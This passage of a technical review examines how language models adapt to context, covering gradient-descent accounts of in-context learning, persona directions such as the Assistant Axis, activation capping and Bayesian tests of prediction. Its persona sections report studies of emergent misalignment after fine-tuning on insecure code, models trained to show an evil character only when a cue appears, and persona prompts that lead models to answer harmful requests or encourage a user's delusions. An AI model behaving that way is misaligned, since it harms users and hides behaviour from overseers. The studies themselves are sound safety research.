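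They then scored a model with random weights, which cannot learn from examples. On attention outputs, this untrained model scored at least as high as the trained one on four of five datasets. On changes in attention patterns, the trained model scored much higher on one dataset (0.31 against 0.05) but slightly lower on two others. The similarity in attention outputs therefore seems to come largely from the architecture rather than from training.

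Deutch and colleagues also identified a difference in how information flows during in-context learning and fine-tuning. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers computed. In ordinary fine-tuning, the change to a layer also depends on later layers, because the error signal travels backward from the output. They tried a version of fine-tuning in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns only from that. This raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

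Their criticism does not apply to the regression experiments, where gradient descent changes a small linear model represented in the activations. Dai and colleagues compare prompting with gradient descent on the transformer's own weights. A language model could do the first kind of gradient descent without the second. The similarity scores also depend on the assumption that every layer performs gradient descent, so they could miss a process that involves only some layers.

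### Order and the number of examples

Another problem is that real models are sensitive to the order of the examples. One gradient step on a whole set of examples adds up their contributions, so reordering them changes nothing. Shen and colleagues therefore argue that real models cannot be doing this kind of gradient descent. They tested LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, on ten orderings of eight news classification examples. Reordering the examples changed the model's output much more when they were in the prompt than when the model was trained on them with gradient descent.

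Deutch and colleagues reply that the contradiction disappears if gradient descent takes the examples one at a time, as in Dai and colleagues' experiments, because later steps then start from weights that earlier examples have changed. But Shen and colleagues tested two variants of gradient descent that can depend on order, and prompting was still more sensitive to order than either. The objection applies equally to exact Bayesian inference that treats the examples as independent, so it does not favour the Bayesian account.

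The number of examples each method needs is stronger evidence that prompting and fine-tuning differ. After fine-tuning on eight examples, LLaMA-7B scored between 36% and 49% on four classification datasets. It needed 512 examples to reach 65–75%, which Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to prompting with far fewer. They suggest that a prompt lets the model recognise a task it already knows, whereas gradient descent has to learn from the examples. The most probable next tokens also differed more between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders.

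Shen and colleagues also point out that the key and query matrices in the regression construction would be more than 99.99% zeros at LLaMA's size, while LLaMA's actual matrices are much less sparse. This is less decisive, because von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues require only certain products of matrices to match their construction, so the individual matrices can look quite different. Shen and colleagues could not test every part of the network that might contain a small internal model. Their results make it unlikely that prompting is equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning, but gradient descent on a smaller internal model remains possible.

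### Context as a change of weights

In 2025, a group at Google Research derived an exact equivalence that holds with softmax attention. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by a feed-forward block whose first matrix is W. Let a be the attention layer's output for the current token without the context, and a + δ its output with the context. They look for a change ΔW that gives the same result when the context is missing:

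(W + ΔW) a = W (a + δ)

The smallest change that works is

ΔW = W δ aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where ‖a‖² is the squared length of a. With single numbers, if W = 3, a = 2 and δ = 1, the block receives 3 × 3 = 9 with the context. The formula gives ΔW = 1.5, and 4.5 × 2 is also 9. For another token with a = 1 and δ = 1, the required change is 3. The context therefore corresponds to a different change of weights for each token.

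The formula holds for any context and any weights, even random ones, so it is not evidence that a model has learned to learn. Dherin and colleagues state that the model never computes ΔW. They also write the weight changes from successive context tokens as gradient steps, but acknowledge that any series of changes can be written this way if the loss can differ at each step. In regression experiments, the implied changes pointed in much the same direction as those from real fine-tuning. This comparison is better evidence than the formula because the directions could have differed.

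Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the result to current transformer designs in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. In one test, they asked Gemma 3, an open Google model, for a Mars weather forecast from the perspective of a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt and changed the weights instead. With high-precision arithmetic, the altered model chose the same token at every step as the original model had with the prompt.

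Although this prompt describes a character, the result explains little about how the model adopts one. To calculate the changes, the researchers first ran the model with the full prompt and recorded each layer's output, repeating this for every new token. The same procedure would work if the prompt were a shopping list. Goldwaser and colleagues also say that the equivalence does not imply that the model runs such a learning algorithm.

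A single change that worked for many inputs would be more informative. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) looked for one by combining the changes for many tokens into a fixed "thought patch". Part of the patch is the average difference between attention outputs with and without an instruction, much like the averages researchers use for steering.

| Task for Gemma 3 (one billion weights) | With the instruction | With the patch only |
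|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers (accuracy) | 100% | 100% |
| French to English (accuracy) | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Country to capital (accuracy) | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Rewriting toxic sentences (toxicity remaining, from 90.5%) | 6.7% | 6.2% |

The last task comes closest to a change of character, because it alters the manner of a text while trying to keep its meaning. The patch removed as much toxicity as the instruction did, but its rewrites were less similar in meaning to the reference versions (62 against 68 on a standard score). A fixed change can therefore reproduce much of an instruction's effect on some tasks. But Mazzawi and colleagues constructed the patch by running the model with the instruction, so its success does not show that the instruction normally acts through gradient descent.

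### What a character prompt would optimise

Gradient descent needs an objective, and in regression the answers in the prompt supply one. The keen-reader prompts that pair each statement with Yes or No fit this pattern. Let xᵢ be the model's representation of a statement, and let yᵢ be +1 for Yes and −1 for No. One gradient step then scores a new statement by

Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · q)

which is a vote among the earlier statements, with those most similar to the new one counting most. If each example adds a similar amount to the logit for Yes, this vote produces the same S-shaped curve as the Bayesian account.

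A passage in a pirate's voice has no questions or answers to train on, but the training objective could be next-token prediction, as in the mesa-optimization experiments. The model would in effect train briefly on the passage, which could easily make pirate words more likely. Giving the model a pirate's opinions as well would require a more general change. Fine-tuning on insecure code can have such broad effects, but it changes the transformer's own weights, and the version of the theory in which context acts like an update to those weights has the weakest support. Gradient descent on a small linear model could change the transformer's character only if earlier layers already represented the text in terms of character.

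Instructions are harder to explain as gradient descent than examples are. A gradient step on the sentence "Speak like a pirate" should make the model more likely to write that sentence, but the sentence contains no example of pirate speech. Shen and colleagues raise the same problem with prompts like "Think step by step", which improve a model's answers without including any example answers. If pretraining has taught the model to turn instructions into suitable internal changes, as a defender could argue, then the gradient of a loss on the prompt no longer explains the switch.

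Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) study a different objective in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, using prompts that contain earlier outputs with scores. They prove that attention can combine these in a way that resembles a standard reinforcement-learning method, giving outputs with higher scores more influence. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions, and a typical character prompt has no scores.

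There is therefore very little direct evidence about characters. The experiments that best support the gradient descent explanation used small networks and numerical tasks, and those on language models mostly used classification or short tasks with known answers. The test with the annoyed robot checked an equation that holds for every prompt. In a real test, researchers would specify the objective, the internal model and the step size in advance, then check whether these predict how a model's answers change as the prompt includes more statements by a character.

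## Persona directions: character as a position in activation space

Research on *persona directions* starts from character, unlike the research on copying, task vectors and gradient descent. The central idea is that a model's hidden states are in different regions of activation space when it writes as a helpful assistant and when it writes as a pirate, so researchers can use a direction between the regions to measure and control the character.

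### Finding a direction

Most of this research uses a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, applied it to personality traits:

1. A language model writes five pairs of system prompts, one asking for the trait and the other discouraging it, and 40 questions that give the trait a chance to show.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt.
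3. Researchers subtract the average hidden state of the answers without the trait from the average with it, which gives the direction v.

Both sets answer the same questions, so the subject matter should largely cancel out. To measure the trait in a new hidden state h, researchers compute its *projection* onto the direction, (h · v) / ‖v‖, which is how far h lies along v. Suppose hidden states have only two dimensions, and outgoing answers average (5, 2) while reserved ones average (1, 2). Then v is (5, 2) − (1, 2) = (4, 0), and the hidden state (4, 7) has a projection of 4, three quarters of the way from the reserved average of 1 to the outgoing average of 5. The 7 doesn't affect the projection because the second component of v is 0. Steering by adding half of v moves the state to (6, 7), which is farther along v than the average outgoing answer.

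Feng and colleagues had another model score the trait in steered answers from 0 to 100:

| Trait | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The model already scored close to the calmest end of the scale. Feng and colleagues attribute its resistance to self-interest to safety training. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors together raised the model's scores for both traits on a personality questionnaire.

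A projection can be informative for reasons unrelated to the direction's label. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues extracted directions for eight styles of reasoning, such as planning and checking, and used projections onto them to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. The predictions were fairly good, but not clearly better than those from random directions.

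### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped 275 roles, from editor to ghost, in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to see where the default assistant lies among them. Each model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts per role, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model sorted the answers by whether they fully played the role, played it while still identifying as an AI, or did not play it. Averaging the activations for each role, separately for the first two groups, gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

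The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Four components captured 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama, which is very few for a space with thousands of dimensions. However, the role components accounted for only 19–34% of the variation in hidden states across ordinary chat answers. The rest probably reflects the answers' content and grammar.

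The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between the roles' positions on it. Bards, ghosts and leviathans were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default assistant was 0.03 from the consultants' end. On the next nine components, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end. The researchers computed the components without the default answers, so the method did not force the assistant to an extreme. But every role was a prompted departure from the default, which may have made distance from the default unusually prominent.

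Lu and colleagues defined the *Assistant Axis* as the average hidden state of default answers minus the average of all the fully played roles. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

Much of this structure seems to come from pretraining. Lu and colleagues fed the post-trained Gemma's answers to its base model and repeated the analysis. The base model's first three components had similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the post-trained model. Some agreement would arise anyway because both models processed the same text, so the steering results are better evidence. When the researchers steered two base models towards the Assistant end, completions of "My job is to" described supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, more often and religious callings less often. The direction therefore separated helpful people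 from other characters before post-training.

In post-trained models, steering changed how fully the model took on a role. The researchers chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models normally played while still identifying themselves as an AI. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it named the laboratory that developed it. When it was steered away from the Assistant end, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. Llama's non-Assistant answers were evenly split between human and non-human characters, while Gemma's were more often non-human. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose, whatever the role.

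### Drift during a conversation

A conversation can move a model along the axis even when no one asks it to play a role. Lu and colleagues had other language models act as users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The hidden states stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

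This *persona drift* could occur because the effects of successive messages add up, or because each answer responds to the latest message and the messages themselves change. The two possibilities predict different patterns. Suppose that an emotional message counts −1, a coding question counts +1 and the model starts at 0:

| Message | Position if effects add up | Change | Position if only the latest message counts | Change |
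|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Emotional | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Emotional | −3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Coding | −2 | +1 | +1 | +2 |

If the effects of successive messages add up, a message's content predicts the change in position exactly. If only the latest message matters, its content predicts the position exactly but the change less well.

Lu and colleagues tested both predictions on 15,000 user messages, using another model to convert each message into a vector representing its meaning. These vectors explained 53–77% of the variation in the next answer's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved from the previous answer's. They concluded that position depends most strongly on the latest message. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that the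 model reflect on its own nature moved it away.

The result is good evidence against a simple running total. But the researchers did not include the earlier conversation as a separate variable in the regression, so they did not measure how much it adds. As Lu and colleagues note, the latest message also reflects what came before, since someone who writes about loneliness in the tenth message has probably written about it in the ninth. A cleaner test would be to send the same message after different conversations.

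One of their case studies suggests that conversation history has some influence. They prompted Qwen to play a broker of illegal financial information. Qwen's position fell when the user asked about the broker's background and rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations. After several such explanations, it was back in the Assistant's range. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the reruns.

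A memoryless response would count against the idea that the model infers one fixed speaker, because evidence from the start of a conversation should still matter at the end. It would count less strongly if the model had learned that the appropriate character changes from message to message, since an ideal predictor would then discount old evidence.

Other studies of drift measure behaviour rather than position on the axis. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. According to Lu and colleagues, Li and colleagues attributed this drift to the model's declining attention to its system prompt. This explanation is mechanical, since the system prompt loses influence as evidence while remaining just as relevant.

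Long coding sessions can also cause drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from ten organisations and found substantial drift in some. Compressing the earlier part of the session did not reliably reverse it, but inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the usual assistant manner. So a little recent text can outweigh a long history. Models that had hardly drifted also rose to the top of the scale after the exchange, so it may impose the manner rather than undo the drift.

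### Activation capping

To test whether movement along the axis causes harmful behaviour, Lu and colleagues prevented the movement. Their method, *activation capping*, sets a minimum τ for the projection onto the axis v, which here has length one:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If τ is 4 and the projection is 1.5, the rule adds 2.5 in the direction of v, which brings the projection up to 4. If the projection is already 6, the rule changes nothing. The researchers applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, at every token.

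The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that asked the model to adopt a harmful persona and then made a harmful request. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same kinds of request without the persona. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. (Anthropic puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary of the study.) The researchers also replayed conversations in which the uncapped models had encouraged a simulated user's delusions or isolation. With capping, the models responded more cautiously to the delusions and suggested contact with other people.

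Capping is a stronger causal test than ordinary steering because it blocks a movement that the prompts themselves produce. But the minimum was close to the average position of default answers, so capping probably pushed many ordinary answers towards the Assistant end too. That push might suppress harmful answers even if movement away from the Assistant end did not cause them. Some harmful answers remained, so keeping the model near the Assistant end is not enough to prevent them all.

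Distance from the Assistant end is also a poor guide to which character has replaced the assistant, so describing a character fully takes more than one direction. In Qwen, "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant end, but the demon prompt led to more harmful answers on the next turn.

Malik and ElSherief (2026) look for several persona directions in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*. They train a classifier to tell whether a prompt contains a persona, remove the direction it relies on, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than chance. To change the persona's strength, they scale the part of the hidden state that lies along the removed directions. In Llama 3 8B, this raised the presence of an Indian cultural persona by 93% or lowered it by 79%, while adding or subtracting a single averaged direction had almost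 no effect. Using a single direction worked better for suppressing refusals in the same model, so the number of directions that matter may depend on the trait.

### Characters that fine-tuning leaves behind

Researchers call the broad malice that can follow training on insecure code *emergent misalignment*. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the internal change responsible (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a small selection of directions, called features. Theirs learned 2.1 million features from some of GPT-4o's pretraining data.

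The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning, then steered with each and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned behaviour. In ordinary documents, the strongest feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and steering away from it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also separated the misaligned models from the others without error.

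Wang and colleagues propose, much like the persona selection model, that fine-tuning strengthens the characters from pretraining that make the bad answers more likely. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm and satire, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement. We would expect this if the model responds to the kind of person who would give the advice, and not only to whether the advice is wrong.

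The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while behavioural tests still found no misalignment. Visible misalignment required 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. This pattern could mean, in Bayesian terms, that the odds of a malicious character had risen from a very low level without yet affecting the answers, but an internal control that affects behaviour only above a threshold would produce the same pattern.

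In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller models on answers to everyday questions that another model had written in the voice of an evil, flattering or fabricating assistant. The evil answers caused much more misalignment than incorrect advice, which caused almost none in these models, unlike in GPT-4o. The evil answers also left scores on a general knowledge test almost unchanged, while incorrect advice lowered them. It is not surprising that the evil answers caused more misalignment, since they were openly malicious.

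The researchers also trained models on a mixture in which the bad character appeared only when the prompt contained a particular cue. The models showed this character when the cue was present and behaved almost normally otherwise. The projection onto a direction for evil rose and fell with the behaviour. Su and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. They also use "latent variable" to mean an internal control on behaviour. This usage does not imply that the model assigns probabilities to different characters.

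### A setting or a belief

Under the simplest interpretation of persona directions, character is a continuous setting that text raises or lowers and later layers turn into suitable language. This interpretation involves no probabilities, and it fits the fairly steady response of many traits to steering. The setting could also affect much more than style. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a direction that tracks how much the default assistant likes a task. When the model plays an evil character, the same direction tracks that character's preferences instead.

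A position could also encode a probability. If hidden states lie at A when the speaker is certainly a pirate and at B when it is certainly an assistant, a point three quarters of the way from B to A could represent a 75% probability of a pirate. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found this kind of encoding in small transformers trained on sequences from known sources. Moving the hidden state to the point for a chosen mixture of sources shifted the network's predictions towards that mixture.

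Yan and colleagues also looked for the code in Llama-3.1-8B, using the same collection of character statements as Bigelow and colleagues. They expressed each hidden state as a mixture of the vectors for three characters, with shares adding up to one. As the prompt grew from no statements to 128, the correct character's share rose from a third to 0.95. A belief would change in this way, but Yan and colleagues call the evidence qualitative because they had no exact posterior for comparison. The starting value is also weak evidence of a prior, since a hidden state that favours none of the three characters would get equal shares whether or not the model had one. The shares would also follow a similar path if the text gradually pushed a setting, rather than a belief, towards one character.

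The two interpretations differ more clearly about intermediate positions. If the position is a setting, every answer from a halfway point should sound mildly like a pirate. If it is a belief, about half of the answers should sound fully like a pirate and the rest not at all, because the model's first few words will establish who is speaking. Lu and colleagues' results contain both patterns. Without steering, models often blended the role with the assistant, as when Gemma introduced itself as "Judge LawBot", an AI. With steering, Llama gave some answers as a human and others as a non-human character. A Bayesian could explain the blend by treating an AI that plays a judge as a separate character, so neither pattern settles the question.

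Successful steering cannot settle it either. Suppose that x is a model's position between assistant and pirate, and that the probability of a piratical answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−x))

At x = −2 the probability is 12%, and adding 4 to x by steering raises it to 88%. These numbers are the same whether x is the log odds that the speaker is a pirate, in which case the experimenter has changed a belief, or only a setting with an S-shaped response. Steering shows that later layers use x, but the two interpretations differ on what x means and how ordinary text determines it.

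It is also hard to show that a steering vector is the direction the model itself uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that many geometrically different vectors produce the same behaviour, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone which concept a vector represents. Steering along one direction can also have very different effects at different points in a conversation, according to *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026).

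Experiments that measure how far ordinary text moves x would be more informative. If x is a belief, each statement should move it according to the evidence that statement provides, but if x is a setting, ten repetitions of "Arr" might move it more than one revealing opinion about the navy.

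## Do models update as probability theory requires?

If context works by copying words or adjusting an internal setting, a model's response to it can follow any pattern that training has made useful. A Bayesian learner is more constrained because its successive predictions must be consistent with one another. Researchers can test a model's predictions for this consistency without knowing its prior or examining its internals.

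### Constraints on a Bayesian learner

Suppose a prompt lists Yes and No answers from one unknown source, and each answer is independent of the others once the source is fixed. The sequence is then *exchangeable*, which means that every reordering of it has the same probability:

P(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ) = P(the same items in any other order)

Because the order of the answers carries no information, a Bayesian's prediction depends only on how many answers of each kind there were. Conversely, Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence (one whose probability stays the same when its items are reordered) behaves like independent draws from a hidden source with some prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, conclude that for data of this kind, a predictor is Bayesian exactly when the sequences it generates are exchangeable.

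Exchangeability implies the *martingale property*, which requires the expected next prediction to equal the current one. If a learner can foresee that the next answer will, on average, make it more confident of Yes, it should already be more confident.

For example, take a source whose probability of Yes could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The smoothing formula for counts then gives (number of Yeses + 1) / (number of answers + 2). After three Yeses in four answers, the probability of Yes is 4/6, or 2/3. Another Yes would raise it to 5/7, and a No would lower it to 4/7. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

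2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 14/21 = 2/3

A predictor that breaks the martingale property on exchangeable data is therefore not doing exact Bayesian inference about a fixed source. But a predictor can have the property without doing such inference. Consider a rule that starts at 50% and moves halfway towards each new answer, to 100% for Yes or 0% for No:

| Answers so far | Probability of Yes, uniform prior | Probability of Yes, halfway rule |
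|---|---|---|
| Yes, Yes, Yes, No | 67% | 47% |
| No, Yes, Yes, Yes | 67% | 91% |

The halfway rule has the martingale property even though it depends heavily on order. From 47%, it moves to 73% after a Yes or 23% after a No, and the average weighted by their probabilities is 47% again. Statisticians call such rules exponential smoothing, and *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning* (2022) gives them as an example of predictions that have the martingale property without exchangeability. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) proves the same point with another rule.

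Plain copying can satisfy these constraints even better. An induction head that predicts each answer in proportion to its past count gives Yes a probability of 3/4 after three Yeses in four answers. That probability then becomes 4/5 if the next answer is Yes or 3/5 if it is No, and the average of the two, weighted by the head's own prediction, is still 3/4. The head's predictions also don't depend on the order of the answers. Neither constraint can therefore distinguish this kind of copying from inference about a speaker.

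Copying that exaggerates the majority lacks the martingale property. If a head squared the counts, three Yes answers and one No would give Yes a probability of 90%. The next prediction would be 94% after another Yes or 69% after a No, for a weighted average of 92%, so the model's own output would tend to drift towards the answer already ahead. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) notes that kernel estimators, which predict from nearby past observations, also lack the martingale property but can approach it as data accumulate.

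### Letting a model continue its own data

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They used three kinds of made-up data:

- coin flips with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of a 1
- numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1
- patient records in which a diagnosis had a probability of 70% with fever and 30% without

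In the coin and number experiments, a prompt said that the draws were independent and came from one distribution, then listed 20, 50 or 100 of them. The model continued the list 200 times, adding either half or twice as many items as it had seen. The researchers shuffled the observed items for each continuation, then calculated two statistics:

1. The average of the first half of each continuation minus the average of the second half. The martingale property implies an expected difference of zero.
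2. The average of (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ₊ₖ) × zᵢ, where zᵢ is a generated item. This should also be zero, because an item should be as closely related to later items as to the next one.

They compared each result with the range that a Bayesian predictor produced on the same task.

With 50 observed coin flips and 25 generated ones, most models were within the range, although GPT-4 was outside it for two of the three coins. With 100 generated flips, models fell outside the range more often. When Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B generated ten times as many flips as they had seen, their output drifted steadily towards 1.

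The bell-curve numbers were harder for the models, partly because each number took several tokens. With a mean of −1, every model shown except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the martingale property. GPT-3.5's numbers had a variance of only 0.71. A Bayesian who knew the variance was 1 would produce numbers with a variance of at least 1, since uncertainty about the mean can only add to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on the patient records.

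Falck and colleagues also measured each model's uncertainty about the coin's bias by how much the estimated bias varied between continuations. A Bayesian's uncertainty should roughly halve when the data quadruple. Uncertainty fell more slowly than this for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data. Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

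The paper concludes that its evidence falsifies the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The evidence against exact Bayesian inference is convincing, but the long continuations are weaker evidence than the short ones. A model with a 1% chance of slipping out of the task at each item would do so at least once in 63% of 100-item continuations. Falck and colleagues recognised this problem, so they removed outlying continuations and focused on short ones.

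GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models in the study, generally did worst. Falck and colleagues suggest that the tuning may have made them less Bayesian. That would fit the theory, because the argument for Bayesian predictions covers only next-token prediction on documents. Fine-tuning a small GPT-3 model on similar coin flips and patient records brought it closer to the martingale property, though it still failed some checks.

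In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a milder result on a more ordinary task. Llama-3.1-8B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. The average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the early shift.

Kim and colleagues point out that the martingale property requires stable averages, but that stable averages do not prove the property holds. We would also expect the later stability if the model copied its earlier answers in proportion to their counts. The early shift matters more for mode switching, because a few lines of context are often enough to change a large model's mode.

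### Bayesian on average

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors. They argue that the useful question is how much accuracy the violations cost. Their measure is the extra log loss, which is how much worse a model predicts than the Bayesian answer does. For examples whose order should not matter, they prove that

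average extra loss of single orderings = extra loss of the averaged prediction + cost of using one ordering

Suppose the Bayesian probability of Yes is 75%, and a model gives 90% for one ordering of the examples and 60% for another. The average of the two predictions is 75%, so it has no extra loss relative to the Bayesian prediction. But the individual predictions have extra losses of 0.13 and 0.07 bits, an average of 0.10 bits per prediction. A model can therefore match the Bayesian probability when its predictions are averaged over orderings, even if it is wrong for every individual ordering.

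The measured losses were small. After 256 random symbols, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.020 bits per prediction with two possible symbols and 0.039 with four. A version with 14 billion weights lost 0.011 and 0.022. These figures include a small correction that keeps any symbol from having a probability near zero.

Raw counting and Bayesian inference give nearly the same answer on long prompts, so short prompts distinguish them better. When there are four possible symbols and the prompt contains only one, raw counting gives the other three a probability of zero. The models did not, and their order-averaged predictions were more than 3 bits closer to the Bayesian answer than to raw counting. Those predictions were about as close to a rule that adds one to every count as to the Bayesian answer, so an induction circuit with smoothing could produce the same results.

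Chlon and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-7B uses internal information about the counts. They copied a small part of its activations from one sequence into another with different counts. This moved the second sequence's logits about 88% of the way toward the first's, while random changes of the same size moved them none of the way.

The effect of order on log loss varied more in practical tasks. On 1,200 general-knowledge questions, averaging over 16 orderings of the examples reduced Qwen2.5-7B's log loss by only 0.0023 nats, with no clear gain in accuracy. When the model had to answer from a set of text passages, averaging over their order reduced log loss by 0.104 nats per token, equivalent to giving the correct token about 11% more probability. The reduction for Llama-3.1-8B was only a tenth as large.

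The reply defends a weaker claim than the one Falck and colleagues tested. Averaging over every ordering removes order effects from any rule, even a non-Bayesian one. For three Yeses and a No, the halfway rule then gives 73%, whereas the Bayesian answer is 67%. So the evidence for Bayesian prediction is how close the probabilities are to the Bayesian ones, not that order effects average out. The experimenter also does the averaging, while a user gets an answer based on one ordering.

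### Small transformers with a known answer

Nobody knows the true prior for a general-purpose language model. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by designing tasks with a known posterior for small transformers.

In one of these tasks, each of 20 symbols maps to a different symbol, and every revealed pair rules out one possible output. After 16 pairs, an ideal predictor gives each of the four remaining outputs a probability of 25%. The transformer's predictions followed this elimination in individual sequences, not only on average.

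Another task used hidden Markov models, for which the order of observations matters. The average error in the transformer's uncertainty rose only gradually as sequences grew beyond the training length, reaching 0.029 bits at 2.5 times that length. The transformer had apparently learned a procedure that also works, though imperfectly, on longer sequences.

These tasks specify the kind of source in advance, whereas a mode switch is more like working out which kind is present. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) uses tasks that require this. In one, a function on the numbers 0 to 15 is either a rotation, which adds the same amount to every number and wraps around after 15, or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. The two are equally likely beforehand. The first input-output pair doesn't help distinguish them, because any given output has a probability of 1/16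 under either. If the function is a rotation, that pair determines all the others, while an arbitrary mapping still has 15 possible outputs for the second input and 14 for the third.

| Pairs that fit one rotation | Odds, rotation to arbitrary mapping | Probability of a rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 15 to 1 | 94% |
| 3 | 210 to 1 | 99.5% |

A transformer with 2.8 million weights learned to follow these probabilities, with an average error of 0.04. When a later pair contradicted the rotation, its predictions changed in a single step, as Bayes' rule requires. If it had only tallied pairs for and against the rotation, its predictions would have changed gradually.

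The same design failed completely when each sequence used new, arbitrary symbols for the numbers, even though a header at the start gave their order. Increasing the network to 316 million weights made almost no difference. The network succeeded when the symbols were arbitrary but stayed the same across sequences, so it needed a stable meaning for each symbol before it could use the evidence.

The model recognised functions that swap symbols in pairs, so that if *a* leads to *b*, then *b* leads to *a*, even when every sequence used new symbols with no stable meanings. Its error in the probability of this type of function was then only 0.003. Dalal and colleagues suggest that an attention head could detect such swaps by the same matching operation that induction heads use, although they did not look for such a head. If they are right, a copying mechanism can supply the evidence for an almost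 exact posterior.

Even an exact match in predictions may not identify the posterior, because different posteriors can give the same prediction, as *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) points out. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads 50%, and so does someone who thinks it is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Their predictions differ only after the next flip, when the first person still gives heads 50% and the second gives 100% to whichever side came up.

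Aswadi and colleagues had a small transformer continue a sequence many times and calculated the share of 1s in each completed sequence. For a prompt with 5 ones among 32 digits, the distribution of these shares closely matched the exact posterior. In a regression task, however, the results for prompts unlike the training data matched neither of the posteriors they had calculated. They could not tell whether the model had departed from Bayes' rule or their method was no longer valid, because the method assumes that the model's output is at least approximately exchangeable.

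General-purpose models did much worse on Dalal and colleagues' swapping task. GPT-4o's average error in the probability of a swapping function was 0.18, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 0.50. The researchers had to estimate the models' probabilities from samples or from the five most probable tokens. The prompt also described the function only as one-to-one, while the reference answer was calculated with a 50% prior for swapping functions, so a model with a different prior could score badly even if it followed Bayes' rule.

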